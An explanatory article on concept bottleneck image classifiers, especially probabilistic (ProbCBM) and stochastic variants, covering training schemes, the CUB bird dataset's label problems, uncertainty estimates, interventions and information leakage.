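# Probabilistic concept bottleneck models and whether their concepts can be trusted

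## How a concept bottleneck classifier works

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first estimates which properties from a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "large size", are present in the input, and then computes its answer from those estimates. The properties are called concepts, and they form a bottleneck because the second step has no other access to the input. A person can read the estimates and correct any that are wrong. An ordinary neural network gives a user little to check because the units in its layers have no names.

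Some classifiers for faces and animals in the 2000s worked through named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (CBMs), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), adapted the idea to deep networks. The survey *What's in the Bottle?*, by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), counts two papers on CBMs from 2020 and 50 from 2025. Much of this work changes what the bottleneck holds. For instance, probabilistic CBMs store a distribution for each concept instead of a single number, so the model can also output how unsure it is.

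### From photograph to species

When a concept bottleneck classifier is given a photograph of a raven, the input x is the grid of pixel values. A deep image network, the concept predictor g, maps x to a list of numbers ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The label predictor f maps that list to a score for each species, and the species with the highest score is the predicted task label, ŷ = f(g(x)). In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g has 112 outputs and f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant.

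Three concepts and three species are enough to see the arithmetic. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give the example of a black bird with a black beak whose size decides between crow and raven. A label predictor for that case could have these weights, which are purely illustrative:

| Species | Black wings | Black bill | Large | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
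| Crow | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Raven | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Herring gull | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose nothing in the photograph gives a sense of scale, and the concept predictor outputs 0.95 for black wings, 0.90 for black bill and only 0.30 for large. The crow's score is 2 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.90 − 2 × 0.30 + 1 = 4.1. The raven gets 3.3 and the gull −2.1. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives probabilities of 69% for crow, 31% for raven and well under 1% for gull, so the model predicts "crow".

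A birdwatcher who can tell that the bird is large replaces the 0.30 with 1. The scores become 2.7, 4.7 and −0.7, and the probabilities become 12%, 88% and under 1%. The model now predicts "raven", without retraining. Replacing a predicted concept with a person's value is called an intervention. It changes a number inside the model but doesn't imply that the concept causes the label, since a concept can be useful evidence for a label without causing it, as swelling can be for arthritis.

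### Four ways to represent a concept

The 0.30 in the example was a probability, but a CBM can also represent concepts in other forms. The simplest is a hard bit. A threshold at 0.5 turns the raven's 0.30 into 0, the same value a wren would get, so the label predictor's input no longer shows that the raven was closer to the threshold. Probabilities keep that difference. Intervening is easy with either form because the user sets the concept to 0 or 1.

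A third option is the logit, the raw score ℓ that the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−ℓ), converts into a probability. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to a logit of about −0.85. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so certainty would require an infinite value. When intervening on a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set its logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. When they gave the label predictor probabilities instead of logits, the error on bird species rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but interventions worked better.

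Concept embedding models (Espinosa Zarlenga et al.) represent each concept by a vector. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and uses both to compute the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. If p is 0.1 but an expert sees that the concept is present, the expert intervenes by setting p to 1, and the label predictor receives c⁺ instead of 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻. Training includes random interventions of this kind, with probability 0.25 for each concept in the published experiments, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

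Vectors can carry much more information than single numbers. With 112 concepts and 16 entries per vector, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user still sees an explanation made of 112 probabilities. The extra capacity raised task accuracy by up to 45 points over bits and probabilities on one synthetic dataset, but it also leaves more room for information leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information about the task label or other concepts beyond what the true concept carries. Hard bits are the usual protection, though they may not always prevent leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard them as free of leakage by definition if the concept predictor learns separately from the task. However, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy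 Comes From on CUB*, point out that a vector of hard bits can still identify the species when all training images of a species share the same concept labels.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training a CBM requires examples with a task label and concept labels, which show which concepts are present. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train with these labels.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the label predictor learns separately to predict the species from the true concept labels. The two are combined only at test time, so the label predictor, trained on exact zeros and ones, then receives values such as 0.95 and 0.30. Sequential training removes this mismatch. The concept predictor learns first, its parameters stay fixed, and the label predictor learns from its outputs, including its errors. If the output for "large"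 rarely exceeds 0.6 even for ravens, the label predictor can compensate with a larger weight. The concept predictor is the same in both schemes, and concept labels are the only labels used to train it.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a single loss:

L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong species predictions and the second penalises wrong concept predictions, summed over all concepts j. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the concept predictor can lower the total loss by making an output less faithful to its concept but more useful for predicting the species. For example, if ravens and crows differ in bill shape, raising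 the output for "large" whenever the bill looks heavy helps separate the two species, whether or not the bird looks large.

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several joint models on images of coloured shapes, then paired the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. As they lowered λ from 1 towards 0.01, each intact model stayed almost perfect at its task, but accuracy after the swap fell to chance, as did agreement with the true concepts. The two predictors in each model had learned an encoding that the other models didn't share. On bird photographs with λ = 1, the swap reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

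Concept supervision alone does not guarantee that the model learns the intended concepts either. In an example from the same paper, wings always appear against a blue background, so a concept predictor can use the background as evidence for "wings" and still match every concept label.

### The CUB bird dataset

Most of the evidence about CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 images of 200 species, which came from Flickr. Paid online workers, recruited through Mechanical Turk, marked the position of each bird and its parts and filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. Caltech warns that the images overlap with ImageNet, on which many image networks are first trained, so a network may already have been trained on some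 CUB test images.

A single worker annotated each image, and workers disagreed over distinctions such as red versus reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow images had the label "black wings", every crow image received it. Koh and colleagues then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote. The remaining 112 became the standard concepts, still in 28 groups. The groups matter for interventions because one answer to "what colour is the wing?" sets every wing-colour concept at once.

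The vote gives all images of a species identical concept labels, whatever each photograph shows. A bird that faces away from the camera is still labelled with a belly colour, and a female can be given the plumage of the more often photographed male. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original annotations of each image and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only annotations that the worker had marked as definite raised the figure to just 84%, so careless guesses do not explain the gap. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker had marked a concept as present and the species-level label marks it as absent. Anyone who wants people to check a CBM's concepts against the picture has to deal with these conflicts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used only CUB photographs in which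 every relevant body part was visible for its experiments with human participants.

### The results of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested their models on CUB and on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients with or at risk of the disease. The X-ray task was to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, came from radiologists who graded each knee individually, so two knees of equal severity could have different concept labels. For X-rays, the table shows the root mean square error, a measure of the typical prediction error.

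| Model | Species error | Bird concept error | X-ray severity error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The ordinary network has no concept outputs, so its concept errors come from a linear model trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the network's internal activations. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. Joint training, which also adjusts the concepts to improve task predictions, recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds.

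To test interventions, the researchers simulated an expert who always gives a concept's true value. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When the simulated expert supplied all ten, the independent model did best, as expected, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received correct concepts. On the bird task, where concepts were corrected in random order, a large improvement required correcting several concept groups.

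Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes. Experts also don't intervene only to correct errors. In the expert study of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the interventions did so. In the rest, participants adjusted concepts, apparently to learn how the model behaves, and they intervened less as they became familiar with it.

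In a last experiment, the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of scene in training, and the researchers shuffled the pairing at test time. The ordinary network's error was 62.7% and the joint CBM's was 48.2%. The CBM probably did better because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many scenes and the background predicts it less well than it predicts the species.

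### Incomplete vocabularies and missing concept labels

An incomplete vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs. If "large" is removed from the example above, crow and raven have the same weights on all the remaining concepts, so the classifier cannot tell them apart through the bottleneck, even with more photographs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the condition for completeness as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts are known, the image holds almost no further information about the task label. Researchers create incomplete vocabularies on purpose to study the problem. For example, the CUB-Incomplete dataset in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps 22 of the 112 concepts, in seven groups.

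Concept labels are missing when a concept is in the vocabulary but some or all training images have no annotation for it. More annotation would solve this problem, but it would not fix an incomplete vocabulary. The risk is that a missing label will be treated as "absent". *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a coding that prevents this, with 1 for present, 0 for absent and −1 for not annotated. The knee X-ray data did not keep this distinction. The study's radiologists had graded most of the concepts only in patients with definite arthritis in at least one knee, and the processing that Koh and colleagues followed entered zeros for everyone else.

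Whether CUB's concepts are complete depends on how they are labelled. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat its 112 concepts as a complete description of the task, while Saralajew and colleagues call the set incomplete. With species-level labels, the concepts are complete almost by construction, because each species has its own combination of them. In experiments by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, label predictors given the true combinations classified at least 98.2% of the birds correctly. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the original annotations of each image reached only 37.5%. Annotation errors account for part of that shortfall, but much of what distinguishes the 200 species is evidently missing from the attributes that a worker could tick for one photograph.

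### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model may give "grey legs" a probability of 0.5 for two reasons. The legs may be hidden in grass, so that even an expert could not tell their colour. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input and remains however much the model learns. Or the legs may be in full view but of a shade that was rare in training. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced with more data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person should review the ambiguous case, while the unfamiliar one is a reason to collect more examples.

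A single probability cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but several concept predictors can. A common method is to train a group of predictors independently and measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no concept runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the group's average probability is the total uncertainty. The average of the predictors' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, which reflects their disagreement, is the epistemic part. If two predictors both output 0.5, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one outputs 0.05 and the other 0.95, the total is still 1 bit, but because each predictor is nearly certain, only 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic. If the predictors have all learned the same mistake, they will agree with one another, and the method will underestimate the epistemic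 part.

### Why accurate concepts can still have the wrong meaning

Concept accuracy is the share of concept labels that the concept predictor gets right on images held back from training. It is the natural first check, and a low value clearly indicates a problem. A high value shows that the outputs match the labels on images like those in the test set, but not what in the image produced the match. Koh and colleagues noted that if test images contain the same accidental correlations as training images, a concept predictor that relies on them will score well.

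In CUB, every image of a species has the same concept labels, so a network could reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its labels, without examining a single wing or leg. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues suggests that real models do something similar. A concept predictor that followed the visible evidence, as the workers recorded it, would match the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, whereas a standard CBM scored 94.8%. The difference probably comes from cues to the species.

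The same researchers built a model that computes each concept from one small patch of the image, so they could see which part it used. When they trained it on species-level labels, the deciding patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. When they trained it on annotations of individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. The swap test described earlier would not detect this problem, because concept predictors that all use the head to identify the species make the same mistakes and are therefore interchangeable.

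Task labels don't prevent a model from learning concepts with the wrong meaning, because the model can still predict the labels correctly from those concepts. Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. It affects users when they intervene by correcting a concept's value. If the output for "curved beak" has followed the species as a whole, the label predictor has learned to treat it as evidence of species. A user who looks at the beak and corrects the value then unintentionally enters information about the species.

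## ProbCBM: representing each concept as a probability distribution

CUB's species-level labels include a belly colour even for a bird photographed from behind. Random cropping during training can also cut off a tail or leg that the labels list as present. A plain CBM outputs one number per concept whether or not the body part is in view. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) proposed ProbCBM, which also outputs an uncertainty estimate for each concept.

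A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector. ProbCBM instead uses a distribution over vectors, an idea from image matching. *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding* (Oh et al., 2018) gives the example of a two-digit number whose first digit is mostly hidden, so that it could be 17 or 47. A single vector has to lie near one of these numbers or between them, whereas a distribution can cover both. With two-dimensional vectors, using distributions instead of single vectors raised the identification rate for partly hidden numbers from 58.3% to 76.0%.

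### From image to concept probability

In ProbCBM, an image network first computes features that all the concepts share. A small module for each concept then turns these features into two lists of 16 numbers, the means μ and the variances σ of a normal distribution:

z ~ N(μ, diag(σ))

The vector z is the concept's embedding, and "diag" means that its 16 entries vary independently. Samples from the distribution form a cloud centred at μ, with a width that depends on σ.

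Each concept also has two anchors, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". These are points in the same 16-dimensional space, which the model learns in training and then uses for every image. To predict a concept, the model draws 50 samples from the cloud and computes a probability for each one from its distances to the anchors:

p(present | z) = s(a · (‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here s is the sigmoid function and a is a positive scale that the model also learns. A sample closer to "present" than to "absent" gets a probability above 0.5. The concept's predicted probability is the average of these probabilities over the samples.

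For example, let a = 1 and put the anchors on a line, with "present" at 2 and "absent" at −2. A sample at 1 is a distance of 1 from "present" and 3 from "absent", so its probability is s(3 − 1) = 0.88. A sample at 0 is equally far from both anchors, so its probability is 0.50. If the model drew only these two samples, it would output their average, 0.69.

ProbCBM uses a second anchor, for "absent", so that images that clearly lack a concept also have a definite location. Kim and colleagues explain that with only a "present" anchor, these images could lie anywhere far from it, and their variances would become much larger than those of images with the concept. A large variance would then often mean only that the concept was absent.

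### What the variance adds

A deterministic model could also output 0.69, since a single point at 0.4 on the same line gives that value. ProbCBM adds a second number, the concept uncertainty, which measures the volume of the cloud. Kim and colleagues compute it as the geometric mean of the 16 variances.

Two photographs can therefore have the same probability of 0.69 for "grey legs" but different uncertainties, which the probability alone does not show. In one, all the samples may lie close to 0.4, meaning the network has placed the image precisely, at a position that is weak evidence for grey legs. In the other, the samples may be scattered across the whole space between the anchors because the legs are hidden and the image is compatible with many positions.

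However, the volume can differ from the spread of the sampled probabilities, because it includes variance in directions that change both distances equally and so leave the probability unchanged. The uncertainty also has no natural scale, unlike the entropy of a yes-or-no concept, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit. It is easier to interpret as a ranking of images from where the concept is clearest to where it is least clear.

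### How the model learns its variances

The concept predictor learns first. Its main loss is cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct concept labels. On its own, this loss tends to shrink the clouds. When a concept is plainly visible, a wide cloud puts some samples nearer to the wrong anchor and so lowers the probability of the right answer. Following Oh and colleagues, Kim and colleagues therefore add a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the cloud and a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For distributions of this kind it equals

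KL = ½ Σᵢ (σᵢ + μᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ)

The logarithm keeps the variances from collapsing to zero, because −ln σᵢ grows without limit as σᵢ shrinks. A dimension with mean 0 adds nothing to the sum at a variance of 1, 1.8 at a variance of 0.01, and 4.1 at 0.0001.

The KL term has a weight of only 0.00005, so it matters most where a narrow cloud fits the concept labels little better than a wide one. Suppose that half of the training photographs with hidden legs have the label "grey legs" and half do not. The best probability the model can give for these photographs is 0.5. A single point midway between the anchors gives this probability, and so does a wide cloud centred there. Both have the same cross-entropy, but the wide cloud has a lower KL term. Ambiguity in the training data can therefore increase the cloud's volume, but this depends on the labels disagreeing when the image is unclear, which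 they do not always do in CUB.

### From concepts to species

ProbCBM uses sequential training, so the label predictor learns second. It takes one sample for each of the 112 concepts, joins them into a list of 1,792 numbers, and uses a linear layer to project the list to a vector h with 128 entries. Each species k has its own learned anchor gₖ, and its probability depends on how close h is to that anchor:

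p(species k) = exp(−d‖h − gₖ‖) / Σⱼ exp(−d‖h − gⱼ‖)

The scale d is another learned number. As with the concepts, the model repeats the calculation for 50 samples and averages the results.

During this second stage, each sampled concept embedding has a 0.5 probability of being replaced by the anchor for its true label. The label predictor therefore learns from both predicted and correct concepts, and learns to use the anchors it will receive when a person intervenes. Other replacement probabilities gave similar accuracy, except for 1, which amounts to independent training.

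Because the projection is linear, a user can trace how uncertainty passes from concepts to species. Suppose one entry of h is 2z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z₁ and z₂ belong to different concepts and each has a variance of 0.5. The variance of that entry is 4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.125, of which z₁ contributes 2. If a person specifies the first concept, the variance of z₁ becomes zero and the variance of the entry falls to 0.125. ProbCBM measures uncertainty about the species by the determinant of the covariance matrix of h, which reflects the volume of the cloud of possible h values in all 128 dimensions.

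### Accuracy on birds and mammals

Kim and colleagues tested ProbCBM on CUB and on Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a collection of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. They kept 45 of AwA2's 85 attributes, dropping those that a photograph cannot show, such as "fast". The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation for task accuracy.

| Data and image width | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
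|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 299 pixels | Plain CBM | 95.6% | 70.8% ± 0.6 |
| | Concept embedding model | 95.4% | 75.9% ± 0.2 |
| | ProbCBM | 95.6% | 71.8% ± 0.5 |
| CUB, 224 pixels | Plain CBM | 95.0% | 67.0% ± 0.6 |
| | ProbCBM without distributions | 95.0% | 67.7% ± 0.4 |
| | ProbCBM | 94.9% | 68.0% ± 0.4 |
| AwA2, 224 pixels | Plain CBM | 97.5% | 87.7% ± 0.4 |
| | ProbCBM without distributions | 97.5% | 88.0% ± 0.2 |
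| | ProbCBM | 97.5% | 88.0% ± 0.2 |

The bird accuracies are lower than those of Koh and colleagues, partly because Kim and colleagues trained all the models here on less heavily distorted images. They did this so that cropping and colour changes would make fewer concept labels false.

ProbCBM classified birds slightly better than the plain CBM, but the distributions explain little of the gain. When the researchers replaced them with single vectors, accuracy at 224 pixels fell by only 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs, and most of the one-point advantage over the plain CBM remained. Oh and colleagues had found a similar result in image matching, where single vectors and distributions both performed almost perfectly once the vectors had more than three dimensions.

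The concept embedding model was about four points more accurate than ProbCBM. Kim and colleagues attribute this to joint training, which lets the embedding model's vectors store information about the species beyond whether each concept is present. ProbCBM's concept predictor receives no signal from the species labels except what the concept labels contain.

The reason to use distributions is therefore the uncertainty they provide. Obtaining it takes little computing time, because the model can use the variances directly and classify from the means without drawing samples. Classifying from the means instead of from samples changed accuracy on CUB from 68.0% to 67.9%. The two methods can still give different probabilities for a single image. In the earlier example, the mean of the two samples is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.69.

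### Does the uncertainty follow ambiguity?

Some of the evidence comes from individual images in which ProbCBM did more than recognise the animal and look up its labels. In AwA2, every deer has the labels "horns" and "spots", but ProbCBM gave both concepts a high uncertainty for a photograph of a deer with neither. For the concept "buff legs" in CUB, a bird with buff legs had a small cloud near the "present" anchor, and one with red legs had a small cloud near "absent". Two birds with hidden legs had larger clouds between the anchors.

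An example from a synthetic dataset is harder to interpret. The dataset's images contain up to four handwritten digits, the concepts are the ten digits, and a 0 and a 1 never appear together. ProbCBM predicted the absence of a 1 with low uncertainty when an image contained a 0, but with much higher uncertainty when it contained neither digit, although nothing was hidden. It may have learned to use a visible 0 as evidence against a 1 instead of detecting the 1 itself.

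For a more systematic test, the researchers covered the centre of each CUB image with a 64 × 64 pixel patch and counted how often uncertainty rose. They compared ProbCBM with a plain CBM, a concept embedding model and a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. They used entropy to measure uncertainty in the three other models. Uncertainty about both concepts and species rose for a larger share of images in ProbCBM than in any of the others. The CBM with dropout did better than the plain CBM. ProbCBM's uncertainty rose less often when each concept had four dimensions instead of 16.

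This test measures whether uncertainty rises when information is missing, but not whether it rises for the right concepts. A patch over a bird's wing should raise the uncertainty about wing colour but not about bill shape, yet a model whose uncertainty rose for every concept would get a perfect score. The researchers did find the more specific effect in examples from the digit dataset, where covering the top half of a 7 sharply raised the uncertainty about the concept "7".

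Larger patches and stronger colour changes also raised uncertainty more, on average over all concepts. When Kim and colleagues sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, the groups with higher uncertainty had lower accuracy on both concepts and species. A user could therefore send the least certain images to an expert.

Later comparisons were less favourable. Mukherjee and colleagues tested ProbCBM on restaurant reviews, with concepts such as good service, and measured how closely each model's uncertainty followed disagreement among human annotators. The rank correlation was 0.34 for ProbCBM, 0.30 for a plain CBM and 0.36 for a group of CBMs. Their own method, which learns from the disagreements directly, reached 0.74 with one of its language encoders. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues,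 2025) found that, on bird photographs, ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. ProbCBM's uncertainty tracked ambiguity in the original experiments, but it does not seem reliable enough to use without checking it on new data.

### Correcting the least certain concepts first

To intervene in ProbCBM, a person states whether a concept is present, and the model replaces the concept's distribution with the matching anchor. The concept's variance becomes zero, so the uncertainty about the species usually falls too.

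Kim and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected the 28 groups of CUB concepts one group at a time. Accuracy rose faster when the expert started with the group that contained the most uncertain concept than when the order was random. This is useful because a real expert has time for only a few corrections. However, the comparison doesn't show that the variance was necessary. A simpler rule, which could be used with a plain CBM, would start with the concepts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5.

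When every group was corrected, ProbCBM classified all the birds correctly. This result depends heavily on CUB's species-level labels, which alone almost identify the species. The label predictor has also learned from many of the same anchors.

Interventions can help much less when a concept is hard to detect. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated images of fictional robots whose type depends on known features, such as the shape of their feet or whether they have knees. At the images' resolution, the concept predictors could detect knees no better than chance. A simulated expert then supplied the correct concepts for robots where changing them seemed likely to affect the prediction. The table shows task accuracy as the number of corrections per robot increased.

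| Task | Model | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common types | Plain CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| | ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| One rare type | Plain CBM | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| | ProbCBM | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |

In the second task, 87.5% of the robots belonged to the common type. ProbCBM assigned every robot to that type, and a single correct answer from the expert did not change its accuracy.

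Skirzyński and colleagues traced the problem to the anchors. When the predictor cannot recognise a concept, the concept's anchors for "present" and "absent" end up almost identical. The probability formula uses the difference between a sample's distances to the two anchors, which can never exceed the distance between the anchors. If the anchors are 0.1 apart and a = 1, the probability always stays between 0.475 and 0.525. This works well for a concept that is present in half of the images and impossible to detect, because the model should output about 0.5 every time. But when a person then supplies the answer, the label predictor receives nearly the same vector for "yes" as for "no".

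A plain CBM avoids this because the correction changes its input from 0 to 1, however poor the concept predictor is. Concept embedding models avoid it because they also train their vectors for "present" and "absent" on the task labels, which pushes the two vectors apart if the concept matters for the task. ProbCBM trains its anchors only on the concept labels, so a correction may have the least effect on the concepts that the model cannot recognise without help. The problem probably didn't appear on CUB because concept accuracy there was about 95%.

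### What the embeddings carry besides the concept

A user of ProbCBM sees only a probability and an uncertainty for each concept, but the label predictor receives whole embeddings, as in a concept embedding model. Two birds can have the same probability and uncertainty for "grey legs" but different embeddings, and the label predictor can use the difference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ProbCBM inherits the problem of information leakage from earlier CBMs and does not solve it.

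The KL term should discourage the embeddings from storing details that do not help predict the concept, although its weight is small. Sequential training should also help because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out, it does not directly reward the concept predictor for encoding clues about the species in an embedding. Such clues can still remain by accident because the embedding comes from features of the whole image, and the label predictor will use any that improve its predictions.

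Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by rounding each model's predicted concepts to "present" or "absent" and entering them as if they were corrections. No concept changed its value, so a model that relied only on those values should have made the same predictions as before. A plain CBM's predictions stayed the same, but accuracy on the affected robots fell by 15.3 points for ProbCBM and 16.4 points for the concept embedding model.

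Some of this loss may not reflect leakage, because an embedding halfway between the anchors shows that the concept is uncertain, and replacing it with an anchor removes that information. A second measurement points more directly to leakage. In one training run, the researchers estimated how much more information each predicted concept carried about the robot's type than the true concept did. The average excess was 0.108 for ProbCBM, 0.098 for the concept embedding model and 0.052 for the plain CBM. The vocabulary in that run lacked some of the robots' foot shapes, so the models had useful information to leak.

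### Why a confident concept can have the wrong meaning

ProbCBM still needs a label for every concept in its training images, and those labels are the only link between a concept and its name. Kim and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty makes label quality less critical. That is plausible when similar images have conflicting labels, because the model can represent the concept with a wide distribution. But consistent labels don't push the model towards a wide distribution, even if it learns to predict them from the wrong evidence.

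In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, a model often used the head to predict concepts about the body. If every photograph of a species has the label "yellow belly", a ProbCBM that predicts this concept from the head will match the label even when the belly is hidden. Training therefore rewards a narrow distribution close to "present" for those photographs too. The low uncertainty is justified because the predicted label is very likely to be right, but it will mislead a user who reads it as "the belly is clearly visible and yellow".

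Testing whether uncertainty tracks error cannot reveal this problem, because the test counts errors against the same species-level labels, so "present" counts as correct for the hidden belly. Probabilistic embeddings do not remove the problem. The masking tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found concept predictions in ProbCBM that depended on the wrong parts of the image.

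The variance also cannot serve as a check on meaning for a more general reason. Oh and colleagues designed their distributions to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input, and ProbCBM uses them in the same way. A single set of network weights computes the distribution for each image, but a different set might fit the training labels equally well and use the belly where the first uses the head. Uncertainty about which set is right is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which a single ProbCBM cannot represent. Its variance can therefore be very small even when the training labels don't determine whether the model should use the head or the belly.

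## Stochastic and energy-based models: concepts that depend on one another

Telling a plain CBM that a bird has black wings changes only its output for that concept. The output for "black tail" stays the same, although the two usually occur together. If the model got both wrong, a person has to correct both, which soon becomes tedious with 112 concepts.

A plain CBM computes each concept's probability separately from the image. The probabilities often agree because they come from the same image features, so a clear photograph of a crow gets high values for both black wings and a black tail. But the model doesn't represent how uncertainty about one concept relates to uncertainty about another. If a bird is in deep shadow, learning that its wings are black should remove much of the doubt about its tail, and a list of separate probabilities cannot express that. ProbCBM has the same limitation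 because it gives each concept its own distribution, and many models that combine concepts through logical rules also assume that the concepts are independent. Stochastic and energy-based CBMs model the concepts together.

### A covariance matrix for the concepts

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the list of concept logits with a normal distribution over all of them:

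η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

For 112 concepts, μ(x) holds 112 means, and Σ(x) is a 112 × 112 matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each logit, and every other entry holds the covariance of two logits. A positive covariance between "black wings" and "black tail" means that when one logit is above its mean, the other probably is too.

To classify a photograph, the model draws 100 sets of logits from this distribution. It converts each logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, then draws a bit that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A linear label predictor computes species probabilities from each set of bits, and the model averages these probabilities. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used bits instead of logits to prevent information leakage.

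The model learns the covariances from the concept labels. An ordinary concept loss adds up a separate penalty for each concept, so predicting the right combinations doesn't lower it further. The stochastic CBM's loss depends on the joint probability of all the labels. Suppose half the dark photographs in the training set show birds with black wings and a black tail, and the other half show birds with neither. A model that predicts each concept separately can do no better than a probability of 0.5 for each, which gives the correct pair a probability of 0.25 and a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. If the two logits vary widely and are strongly correlated, about half of the sampled logit pairs are high for both concepts and half are low for both. The correct pair then gets a probability close to 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.69.

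The model learns to predict the concepts and the species jointly, so the loss also includes a term for the species. A third term penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹. A zero entry means two concepts are independent given all the others, so the penalty favours a model with few direct links between concepts.

All images can share one global matrix, which a user can display as a map of the concepts that go together, or the network can predict a new matrix for each image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend predicting one for each image unless there is good reason to think that the dependencies are the same across all images.

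### How one correction changes the other concepts

When a person corrects a concept, the model fixes that concept's logit and computes the distribution of the rest given the fixed value. For two concepts, the standard formulas for a normal distribution are

new mean of η₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) · (η₁ − μ₁)

new variance of η₂ = Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁² / Σ₁₁

Let η₁ be the logit for "black wings" and η₂ the logit for "black tail". Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a person corrects only the wings, setting η₁ to 2, the mean of η₂ becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and its variance becomes 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The probability of a black tail, computed at the mean, rises from 0.50 to 0.83. Averaging over samples gives about 0.82.

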